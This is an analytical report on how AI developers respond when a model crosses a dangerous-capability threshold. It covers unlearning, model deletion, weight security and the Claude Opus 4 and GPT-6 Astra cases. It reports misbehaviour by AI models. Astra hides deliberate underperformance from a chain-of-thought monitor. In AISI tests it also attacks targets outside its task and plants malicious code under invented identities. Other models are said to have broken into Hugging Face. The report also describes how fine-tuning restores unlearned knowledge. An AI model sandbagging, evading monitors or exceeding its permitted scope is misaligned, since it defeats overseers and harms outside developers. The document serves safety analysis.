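Unlearning is meant to remove a model's dangerous knowledge, whereas refusal training only hides it. In one widely studied method, researchers train the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal signals but ordinary text leaves them mostly unchanged. Afterwards, the model may score close to chance on questions about dangerous viruses, for example, but nearly as well as before on other subjects.

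That score can be misleading. Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model treated this way on ten unrelated examples, and it regained most of the hazardous ability (*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, 2024). Ten unrelated examples could not have taught the model virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

The same year, Deeb and Roger tested this more directly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing some of the facts did not help in inferring the others, so a model that had lost the information should have failed. Instead, it recovered 88% of its original accuracy. Attackers who know a little about a subject could therefore recover much of what the developer thought it had removed.

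Keeping dangerous material out of training provides longer-lasting protection than removing the knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by post-training methods could withstand. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering cannot fix a model already trained on the material, but a developer could use it when training a replacement.

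*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, also from 2025, offers a compromise. The researchers used unlearning on a model and then trained a partly randomised copy to imitate it. The copy learned the model's behaviour without most of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden. At its strongest, the method resisted recovery about as well as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the compute. The models were small, so the saving might differ for frontier models. If the saving held, durable removal would take most of the compute of a new training run, while methods that need little compute leave a model whose dangerous capability a thief could probably restore. In either case, the company must still delete or store the original weights.

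### Orders to destroy models in the United States

Governments have already forced companies to destroy trained models, though for reasons other than dangerous capabilities. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures and had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with its users' photos or videos. It also had to confirm in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the models.

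In March 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The FTC alleged that their weight-loss app, marketed to children as young as eight, had collected children's data without proper parental permission. The companies agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

These settlements show that a regulator can order a company to destroy a model and anything else it built from the same data. Requiring a sworn statement also gives executives a personal reason to search properly. But the orders were meant to stop companies from benefiting from data they should not have had, and the models were not dangerous. If Everalbum had overlooked an old backup, it would have breached its order, but nobody could have used the file to kill thousands of people. A search for copies of a dangerous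 model has to be much more reliable.

Another difference is that both companies had to delete personal data as well as models, so they could not simply repeat the training. An AI developer that deletes a dangerous model would normally keep its data, because it acquired the data lawfully and other models depend on it. An order modelled on the FTC's would therefore do little to stop the developer itself from rebuilding the model unless it also banned retraining, as Anthropic's 2025 rule did.

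### Is deletion safer than offline storage?

Anyone who prefers deletion to offline storage has to believe that even the most secure storage leaves a high enough risk of theft to justify losing the model. The case for deletion is also much stronger if rivals will not soon have an equally dangerous model.

Theft is a concern because, as Joseph told 80,000 Hours, "No one has perfect security." Even a 2% chance of theft each year would add up to about 18% over ten years. However, in explaining its May 2025 revision, Anthropic played down theft as a source of weapons risk. Its scenarios involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to follow from a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from stolen weights. It therefore excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop.

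That reasoning is weaker for a model found to have passed the threshold during training. Customers don't have access to it yet and can't jailbreak it, so most of the remaining risk of outside misuse comes from theft. A thief could publish the weights, which would give many people the model without safeguards at once.

The claim that no storage is secure enough is harder to defend. Anthropic thought that an isolated network could meet its standard. But the standard did not cover states that specifically targeted the company, because further testing was supposed to confirm that the model would not meaningfully help them. If a model could help a state's weapons programme, an isolated network may not be adequate. Offline drives with a divided key would be considerably harder to steal, and a developer should have to explain why even these are not enough before it destroys the model.

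One advantage of deletion over better security is that it makes it harder for the company to change its mind. Future executives under commercial pressure could bring a stored model back into use, and Anthropic removed its deletion rule from its policy within two and a half years. But a company determined to have the model could retrain it, at a cost that falls every year.

A company's lead over its rivals may be short. At the 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic estimated, a rival with a quarter of the developer's effective compute would reach the developer's current level in less than five months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models that exceeded AISI's cyber trend, came from different companies.

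Anthropic has changed its view of how much other companies' models should matter. In 2023 it excluded their language models when it measured the risk from its own, to avoid a race to the bottom. By 2025 it had reserved the option of lowering its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, and said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

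Deleting a dangerous model's weights reduces the risk of theft even if a rival has an equally dangerous model. If two companies hold such models and each has a 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 4%. If one company deletes its weights, that falls to 2%. The benefit disappears only if the rival publishes its weights or protects them so badly that theft is nearly certain.

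For most models past a threshold, it is better to lock them down and move them offline, and to delete them only if the company cannot keep them safe there. Version 2.1 set out roughly this order. Storing a model also allows for a false alarm, because the company can bring it back if it finds that its test was too easy.

### What deletion would destroy

The model is the best evidence of how the overshoot happened. To carry out the post-mortem that the 2023 rule required, researchers would need to retest the weights with better elicitation and find out how much the earlier tests missed. The same error may affect the company's other models. If the company deletes the weights first, it will have only the old results, which it already knows are wrong.

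A dangerous model may still be useful, which is a reason to lock down its weights rather than delete them. A model that can find flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them, and Anthropic suggested in a 2023 policy that a small group of vetted researchers might use a model with dangerous biological abilities to study cancer. Anthropic also said in the policy that it might later move a model to a lower safety level if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, and a stored model could then become usable. The case for keeping the weights is weaker if the company can get the same help from a safer model.

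A deletion policy might make the tests less reliable, because the prospect of deletion could give a model a motive to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, as Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview. Storing the weights offline instead might weaken that motive, although the model would still lose access to the world.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included future research, users' attachment to particular models, the behaviour of models that try to avoid being shut down, and the possibility that models' welfare matters. The promise covers only preservation, so Anthropic can still withdraw a model from customers and keep its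 weights offline.

For almost four months, this preservation promise overlapped with the deletion rule in version 2.2. If Anthropic had discovered that a released model was past a threshold and could not store it securely, the rule would have required it to delete the weights and the promise would have required it to keep them. Version 3.0 removed the conflict by dropping the deletion rule. The promise doesn't cover a checkpoint found to be past a threshold partway through training, unless Anthropic has already put it to significant internal use, so Anthropic could still delete the kind of model its 2023 rule was written for.

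## Adding security and restricting use after the model exists

A developer that keeps a dangerous model usually wants to use it for research, for its own work or for customers, which it can't do while the model is in offline storage. It therefore has to raise its security to the level the model requires and restrict who can use the model and for what. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists both measures as common elements. How much a developer can still achieve after a model has crossed its threshold depends largely on how long each measure takes.

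### What each level of security requires

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for weight security. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and defines five levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access controls, regular software updates |
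| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights even during use, four independent layers |
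| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervised access for everyone, formal checks of key hardware, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. Higher levels have more layers because a well-resourced state may know of many software flaws that the software's makers have not found, and can use them to get through one layer after another.

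Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft because frontier model weights fill terabytes. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the only link out carries 1 megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days of continuous copying, which gives the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

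RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. A company could build hardware defences against a foreign intelligence service and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten copy on an ordinary server.

Anthropic's standard for the weapon threshold covers roughly the outside attackers in RAND's level 3, but it excludes sophisticated insiders. Version 2.2 defined these as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. They are the employees best placed to copy the weights. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of RAND's level 3.

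### How long the measures take

RAND listed several urgent security measures and thought a company could complete most of them within about a year if it made them a priority. They include moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and hiring outside experts to attack the defences. A company that already tracks permissions can cancel most of them within hours, as it would in a lockdown. But changing how people work presumably takes much longer, because researchers who lose direct access need another way to run their experiments.

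How long it takes to build an isolated network depends on its purpose. Anthropic counted a network used only to store the weights among its faster interim measures. RAND put completely isolated networks for training and research among the advanced measures that might take five years, along with new hardware for running models without exposing their weights. A network for training and research has to support the company's daily work as well as protect the weights.

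The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls intended to bring AI data centres to level 5 by 2028 or 2029, which fits RAND's five-year estimate. Its first version focuses on facilities, hardware and workforce because companies have to plan these years ahead. A developer that discovers today that its model is dangerous can't quickly rebuild its data centre or replace the chips.

RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before spending heavily on the next. But if a company may need several levels within a few years, RAND suggests starting the slowest measures in parallel. A developer worried about overshoot would therefore begin some of the work for levels 4 and 5 before any test shows that it is needed.

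### Where developers stand

The security levels publicly attributed to companies are mostly outsiders' estimates. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of an earlier talk, put most developers at level 2 or 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Anthropic's first Mythos model appeared, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. The two estimates use different methods, so they are weak evidence of how much security improved in between.

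An average can also hide a serious gap. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common. RAND's level 2 already requires companies to keep weights off local devices, so a company that allowed them there would fail level 2 however good its other defences were.

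Plans to stop states from stealing model weights are also weak. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and judged that Anthropic was not on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans went only as far as level 4. Anthropic has since made protection against the best-resourced states a recommendation for the whole industry, and its own contribution is research projects.

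*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls it plausible that models' biological abilities will jump within six to twelve months, as their cyber abilities did with Mythos. Most of RAND's priority measures would take that whole period to implement, and reaching security level 5 would take several times as long.

Some of RAND's experts thought the level 3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, a developer could not rely even on level 5 security to stop such a state from stealing a model that remained in use.

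### The risk of theft during an upgrade

Security added after a model exists protects less than security built beforehand, because the weights are exposed while the company builds it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model under the old security has a 1% chance of being stolen each month. The chance of theft during an upgrade lasting n months is then 1 − 0.99^n, or about 6% over six months.

| Length of upgrade | 1% monthly risk | 0.5% monthly risk | 0.2% monthly risk |
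|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 5.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 11.4% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 5 years | 45.3% | 26.0% | 11.3% |

The exposure begins when the model crosses the threshold, which may be long before the upgrade starts. If a developer takes four months to discover the crossing and six months to improve its security, the risk over the ten months is nearly 10%, or about 1% a month. If the improved security then reduces the monthly risk to 0.1%, the six months of upgrading carried about as much risk as the next five years. A developer that had finished the upgrade before the crossing would have avoided those six months of higher risk.

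Nobody knows the monthly risk of theft, and it probably isn't constant. A thief may also already be inside the network when the upgrade begins. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders go undetected for years, so a developer should search for intruders before trusting its new defences.

Upgrading security doesn't recover copies of a model that someone has already taken. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A stolen model is also cheap to run. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

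Security added late also does not recover knowledge that has already spread. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that the methods behind a model usually can't be isolated in one file. Someone can pass on part of this knowledge in a short conversation or by letting another person see a screen.

### Trading productivity for security

A company that can't wait for better technology can improve security somewhat right away by accepting slower work. The simplest way is to give fewer people access. If 200 employees can access the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of stealing them or letting an outsider take over their account, the combined risk is about 2% a month. With 20 employees the risk falls to 0.2%, and with one to 0.01%, although theft through software flaws would remain possible.

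If only one employee had access to the model, all work on it would have to go through that person, and nobody else could check what they did. RAND's level 3 calls for several people to authorise sensitive access, so a sensible minimum is more than one. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to something like the low tens. Others thought a cut that deep unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

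Staff lose less productivity if they can work through software that runs the model without letting them copy it. RAND recommends such software because most uses don't require anyone to read the full weights. But a company has to build the software and check it for flaws, which is harder during an emergency.

### Interim measures

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed temporary protections against misuse as well as theft. In version 2.2, Anthropic's examples were blocking certain responses, switching to a less capable model for a particular subject, and making its automated monitoring more sensitive.

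As with theft, these temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard. A temporary filter could do this by blocking more than necessary. For example, blocking every detailed question about viruses takes less tuning than separating vaccine research from weapons work, but it also blocks legitimate questions from vaccine researchers. Anthropic promised that if several measures were safe enough, it would use the one that changed least for customers.

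The isolated storage network was presumably quicker to build than full security because it served a single purpose. If a company could move the weights there within a week, the illustrative 1% monthly risk of theft would mean about a 0.2% chance of theft during the move, compared with 6% over a six-month upgrade. The network protects the weights only while they stay there, so it does little for a model that customers are using.

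A company needs evidence that a temporary measure works, and an emergency leaves little time to collect it. In 2023, Anthropic expected experts to spend at least many dozens of hours per dangerous subject trying to break its safeguards. A filter that engineers wrote over a weekend would not have been through such a test. Anthropic's 2025 policy let two executives judge whether a temporary measure was good enough, without requiring the board's approval.

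If no interim measure was adequate against misuse, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and replace it with one below the threshold. It could bring the original model back once the full standard was in place. If no interim measure was adequate against theft, the last resort was to delete the model.

### When a released model proves more capable than its tests showed

A developer might release a model after a reassuring test, only for someone to find a prompting method six months later that makes it succeed at the dangerous-capability evaluation tasks. Under its 2023 rule, Anthropic would close the model to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a safety emergency. If they did, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. It would also keep customers informed, support them, conduct a post-mortem and change its policy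 to prevent a repeat.

Anthropic thought the safety buffer would make withdrawing the model unnecessary in most cases. But the discovery shows that the original test was wrong, and the developer can't know by how much until it tests again. If the error was larger than the buffer, customers may have been using a model past the threshold since its release.

Closing the service to new customers also doesn't stop an attacker who already has an account. The rule suits a model sold to a limited number of known businesses, because staff can ask each one how it uses the model. Staff couldn't ask millions of individual users, so they would have to search records of past requests instead.

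Those records might not exist. Anthropic's 30-day logging rule covered only models it had placed above the threshold, so it did not cover an under-elicited model that had been placed below. To be able to investigate such a model, a developer has to keep logs from the start, which reduces its customers' privacy somewhat.

Anthropic suggested, as an example, that if a newly discovered weakness allowed catastrophic misuse of a model above the threshold, the company should fix it within half the time someone would realistically need to cause the harm. If an attacker needed 60 days to turn the model's help into a weapon, the company would have 30 days. For an attack on computer systems, it might have only hours.

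### Restrictions short of withdrawal

A developer can restrict only the dangerous uses of a model. The most selective way is to limit access to vetted users. In 2023 Anthropic reserved this for limited cases where a legitimate use can't be separated from the dangerous ability, as in its example of cancer research. By 2025 it required the controls on these users to provide assurance equivalent to its normal safeguards, for example by combining vetting, secure access, monitoring and incident response plans. The split between Fable and Mythos currently follows this approach.

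Vetting takes time, and a vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Vetting works best if the developer introduces it before release. A company can open access in stages, starting with a few organisations it can watch closely and adding more if nothing alarming appears. In 2025 Anthropic said it would consider phased releases and tiered access for models with advanced cyber abilities. If the developer discovers during a staged release that the model has passed a dangerous-capability threshold, it has fewer customers to investigate, and restricting access affects fewer people.

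Blocking dangerous subjects affects more users but takes effect immediately. A more sensitive filter catches more misuse but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day. If making the filter more sensitive raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, it will block 100,000 of those requests instead of 10,000.

Passing blocked requests to an older model makes blocking less disruptive for users. For example, Opus 5 answers the biology questions that Fable's filters block. The developer should retest the older model before relying on this. It probably used similar tests to clear that model, so whatever made it underestimate the newer model may have made it underestimate the older one too.

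The developer can also switch off features that give users more control over the model. Anthropic warned in 2025 that safeguards might be impossible to defend if untrusted customers could fine-tune the model without moderation, so fine-tuning is an obvious feature to suspend first. If a partner runs the model in its own data centre, the developer may need the partner to make the change, because a filter on the developer's own website doesn't apply there.

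Even after a developer fully withdraws a model, users keep the answers they have already received, and someone may have trained another model on them. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, among the ways to steal a model. Withdrawal is still the most effective response for a hosted model, because nobody outside the developer can send it another request unless a partner still runs it or someone has taken a copy.

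### Use inside the company

A developer can delay a model's public release while continuing to use it internally. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that if expert testing showed a model could help with a terrible misuse, Anthropic would keep it internal until its safeguards had improved. This protects against misuse by customers, but a thief could still reach the weights, which remain on machines that staff use every day.

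Internal use is also risky, because an employee could ask for dangerous help, or a model that researchers have allowed to run programs could take actions nobody intended. Anthropic's 2023 deployment rules for models above the threshold therefore covered internal use, including research and generating training data. The company promised to monitor the logs of this use for harmful requests and for unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world.

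Joseph expected limits on internal access to matter mostly at higher levels of danger. For models that tried to escape or copy themselves, he thought Anthropic would want to separate staff into groups with different access and add precautions before training began. In May 2024 the company had not yet worked out what those precautions would be.

A developer that holds back a model's release should decide separately how the model can be used internally. If the model has passed a weapons threshold, it might be acceptable to let a few researchers study it through restricted software, but giving it to every engineer as a coding assistant would expose it to many more accounts and machines. If the concern is that the model might act on its own, wide internal use could be the most dangerous deployment, because the model would be working inside the systems that hold its weights.

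### Why released weights leave no way back

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. If such a model later turns out to be past a threshold, the developer can remove the file from its website, but it can't remove the copies people have already made. For those copies, it has no customer accounts to close, no requests to filter and no logs to search. Users can keep running the version they have even if the developer publishes a safer one.

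RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. In 2023 Anthropic doubted that a model above its threshold could pass the required safety tests if the company released the weights, because users could fine-tune the safeguards away.

A developer that publishes a model also has to allow for much more future elicitation than one that hosts it. A hosted model's margin only has to last until the next test, after which the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but a published model's margin has to last for as long as anyone might keep a copy. Anthropic has informally estimated that better post-training contributes a factor of about 3 a year. At that rate, those gains alone would use up a sixfold buffer in about 20 months. An old model might benefit less than a new one, but if it benefited just as much, the developer could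 do nothing about it.

A developer that intends to publish a model can reduce this risk by offering it as a hosted service first. Several months of use might reveal abilities that the tests missed, and the company could still restrict access at that point. The delay hinders researchers who need the weights, and it does not protect against methods invented after publication.

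## Two cases: Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced that they could not rule out a model having passed a dangerous-capability threshold. Anthropic said this about Claude Opus 4's weapons-related capabilities in May 2025, and OpenAI said it about GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack capabilities in August 2026. Neither company had published the model's weights, so both could still add protections. Anthropic had started building its protections before it knew that any model needed them, while OpenAI was still installing many of Astra's when it received the test results.

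### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 it had released every model under ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse requests about weapons and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was for models past the weapon threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company's most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. The company had started work on the safeguards anyway, because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold.

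Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May without having determined whether the model needed that level. Anthropic explained that its policy required the higher level in cases of doubt.

The Opus 4 system card describes a trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. A written plan is far from a working weapon, so the trial did not show that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer argue that the model was clearly below it. The company did rule out needing the next safety level, ASL-4.

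Anthropic lists three parts of its ASL-3 protection against misuse: classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time, more powerful classifiers that search for jailbreaks afterwards, and access without the blocking for some users. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that, to protect against theft, Anthropic limited outbound traffic so that nobody could easily copy out the full weights.

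If Opus 4 was below the threshold, it did not overshoot, and activating the ASL-3 safeguards was a false alarm. If it was above, then under the strict definition it overshot for as long as Anthropic was unsure, but the public never had the model without those safeguards. The more serious exposure would have come earlier, between the model crossing the threshold in training and the stronger security taking effect. Anthropic's announcement gives neither date, so the length of that period is unknown.

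The required safeguards were in place at release partly because Anthropic had narrowed the requirement that month so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Outsiders had no means of objecting because safety policies like Anthropic's were voluntary and the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out at the time.

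### What acting on "cannot rule out" costs

A developer that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing will miss fewer crossings but raise more false alarms. To estimate how many, suppose a test's estimates of a model's effective compute are correct on average, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The developer could add safeguards only when its best estimate reaches the threshold, T, or it could add them unless the test shows with 95% confidence that the model is below T.

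| Model's true position | Chance of acting on the best estimate | Chance of acting on "cannot rule out" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 T | 84% | Over 99% |
| T | 50% | 95% |
| T/2 | 16% | 74% |
| T/4 | 2% | 36% |
| T/8 | 0.1% | 9% |

For a model exactly at the threshold, the cautious rule cuts the chance of a miss from 50% to 5%. But the developer would also add safeguards to about a third of models with only a quarter of the dangerous level of effective compute. At Anthropic's estimated rate of growth, those models are nearly five months from the threshold.

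Whether to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed crossings depends on how much harm each does. If a missed crossing does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, a developer should act whenever the chance of a crossing is above about 2%. A false alarm also does less harm if the developer will soon need the safeguards anyway. Anthropic has judged a later model, Mythos 5.1, to be past the weapon threshold, so even if Opus 4 was a false alarm, much of the work on ASL-3 would have been needed later.

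The rule protects less against under-elicitation, because the calculation assumes that the test is right on average. If the test understates every model's effective compute by a factor of five, the developer would act on only a quarter of models at the threshold, even under the cautious rule.

Refusals are a common cause of understated capability scores, and they are easy to correct for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question test of the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure and treats Astra as High for biology, the level at which a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. It described this classification as a precaution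 that it might reverse after further laboratory studies.

### How OpenAI's assessment of Astra changed

OpenAI has a higher level, Critical, for which it requires protection even during development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity.
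- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert judgement and evaluations run "over the past few days".

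| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | Training and protections |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI is adding stricter controls and pauses Astra work that does not meet them |
| 18 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Many tasks are still paused, and the largest planned training run is on hold |
| 28 August | Cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI restarts the large run |
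| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Release begins, with the strongest cyber abilities restricted |

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but the pause is weak evidence of how it responds to a capability threshold. OpenAI reported the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause included some of Astra's training and followed a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Neither post gives the dates of the pause, so it may have ended before OpenAI had any sign that Astra was Critical.

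The hold on the largest run is more directly relevant to overshoot, because the larger runs that OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra and would have produced models still further past the threshold. But OpenAI resumed the large run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It resumed because it had put new safety and security requirements in place for the run, not because it had decided that the model was safe without them.

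### The evidence for Critical

On ExploitBench, a public test of turning 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI gave this limited weight because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

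OpenAI's experts then gave Astra two real targets, a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened. They supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

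Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The first condition for Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published expert tests cover two, so it is reasonable to argue that Astra was near the threshold rather than over it. But OpenAI had little basis for choosing the lower rating, because two attacks on hardened targets had succeeded and, as it notes, the public results are minimums.

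### What the framework required during development

For a High model, OpenAI's 2025 framework required security controls during development, but most other safeguards only before wide use. For a Critical model, it also required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI planned a release. If the model had Critical cyber ability, the framework's table of thresholds required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

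Because the instruction used the word "specified", OpenAI could end the halt by deciding what the standard was, before it had built anything. The general requirement went further, since a safeguard that exists only on paper does not reduce risk. Together they required OpenAI to stop, write the standard, and then continue only with work that the new safeguards covered.

OpenAI's response roughly followed that pattern, but there is no record that it stopped first. On 7 August it said it was introducing isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption and other protection for the weights, monitoring, and sandboxed execution, in which a model's programs run sealed off from other systems. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet these requirements. Eleven days later it reported that some Astra training and evaluation met them and could continue.

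Whether this breached the framework depends on when OpenAI finished specifying a Critical standard, and none of its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September gives a date. If it had finished by the night of 6 August, it did not have to halt everything. If it wrote the standard over the following weeks, the work that continued during them is hard to reconcile with the instruction to halt. Another defence is that the halt applied only to a model that had reached Critical, and OpenAI did not make that finding until 1 September, by which time it considered its safeguards sufficient. This reading makes the instruction almost useless, because a company could avoid the halt by taking longer over its tests.

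### Whether Astra overshot

Astra probably overshot the threshold, by an unknown amount. OpenAI was still putting the stronger controls in place on 7 August, and it paused some activities because they fell short. If the version it tested that week was already Critical, the model existed before the protection it needed was in place. The uncertainty is whether the version OpenAI rated on 1 September was more capable than the one it had tested in early August.

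Astra may have become Critical well before the August tests, while OpenAI's monitoring was still weaker. The model was already in training at the time of the two-week pause. Until OpenAI rebuilt its research systems that summer, it mainly monitored internal deployments and its frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor all training and testing in which models used tools.

To narrow this down, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI last tested a checkpoint that came out below Critical, and how much training separated it from the one tested in August. OpenAI's three posts do not include this information, and the system card's account of the cyber tests gives no dates for earlier checkpoints. The card mentions "interim model checkpoints" in a biology test, so OpenAI was testing Astra before training finished, at least in biology. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised tests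 during development, but it had by then dropped the rule requiring one at every doubling of effective compute.

OpenAI had earlier prepared for the lower threshold, High, by planning as though each new model could reach it in cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, and Astra reached Critical about six months later. A developer that had begun work on Critical safeguards when its first High model appeared would have had about six months to finish them.

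### The new monitoring and its cost

During development, OpenAI runs detectors on the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model that can attack other computers could therefore keep running for about an hour after the system surfaces a concern.

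OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, though this varies widely between tasks. At that rate, a company with a fixed amount of computing for such work would use about a sixth of it for monitoring. OpenAI also reported that the stronger security caused great cost and delays to its research, but did not quantify either.

The monitors partly depend on a model revealing its intentions in its chain of thought, and Astra does this less reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI instructed both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time, but it caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to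 underperform in secret.

OpenAI's other ratings for Astra, below Critical for biology and below High for AI self-improvement, rely on scores that a model could deliberately lower. In the tests, Astra hid its underperformance only when told to, and OpenAI has not reported that it does so unprompted. But the framework calls for either testing that overcomes deliberate underperformance or an upper estimate of what the model could do, and a monitor that misses nine cases in ten cannot provide that kind of testing.

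### What the UK AI Security Institute found

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra to see how it would behave when a task was difficult and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI gave Astra a cybersecurity challenge without specifying whether it was allowed to use the internet. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, first using invented identities and useful contributions to win the developers' trust. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra still did this in 2 of 500 runs.

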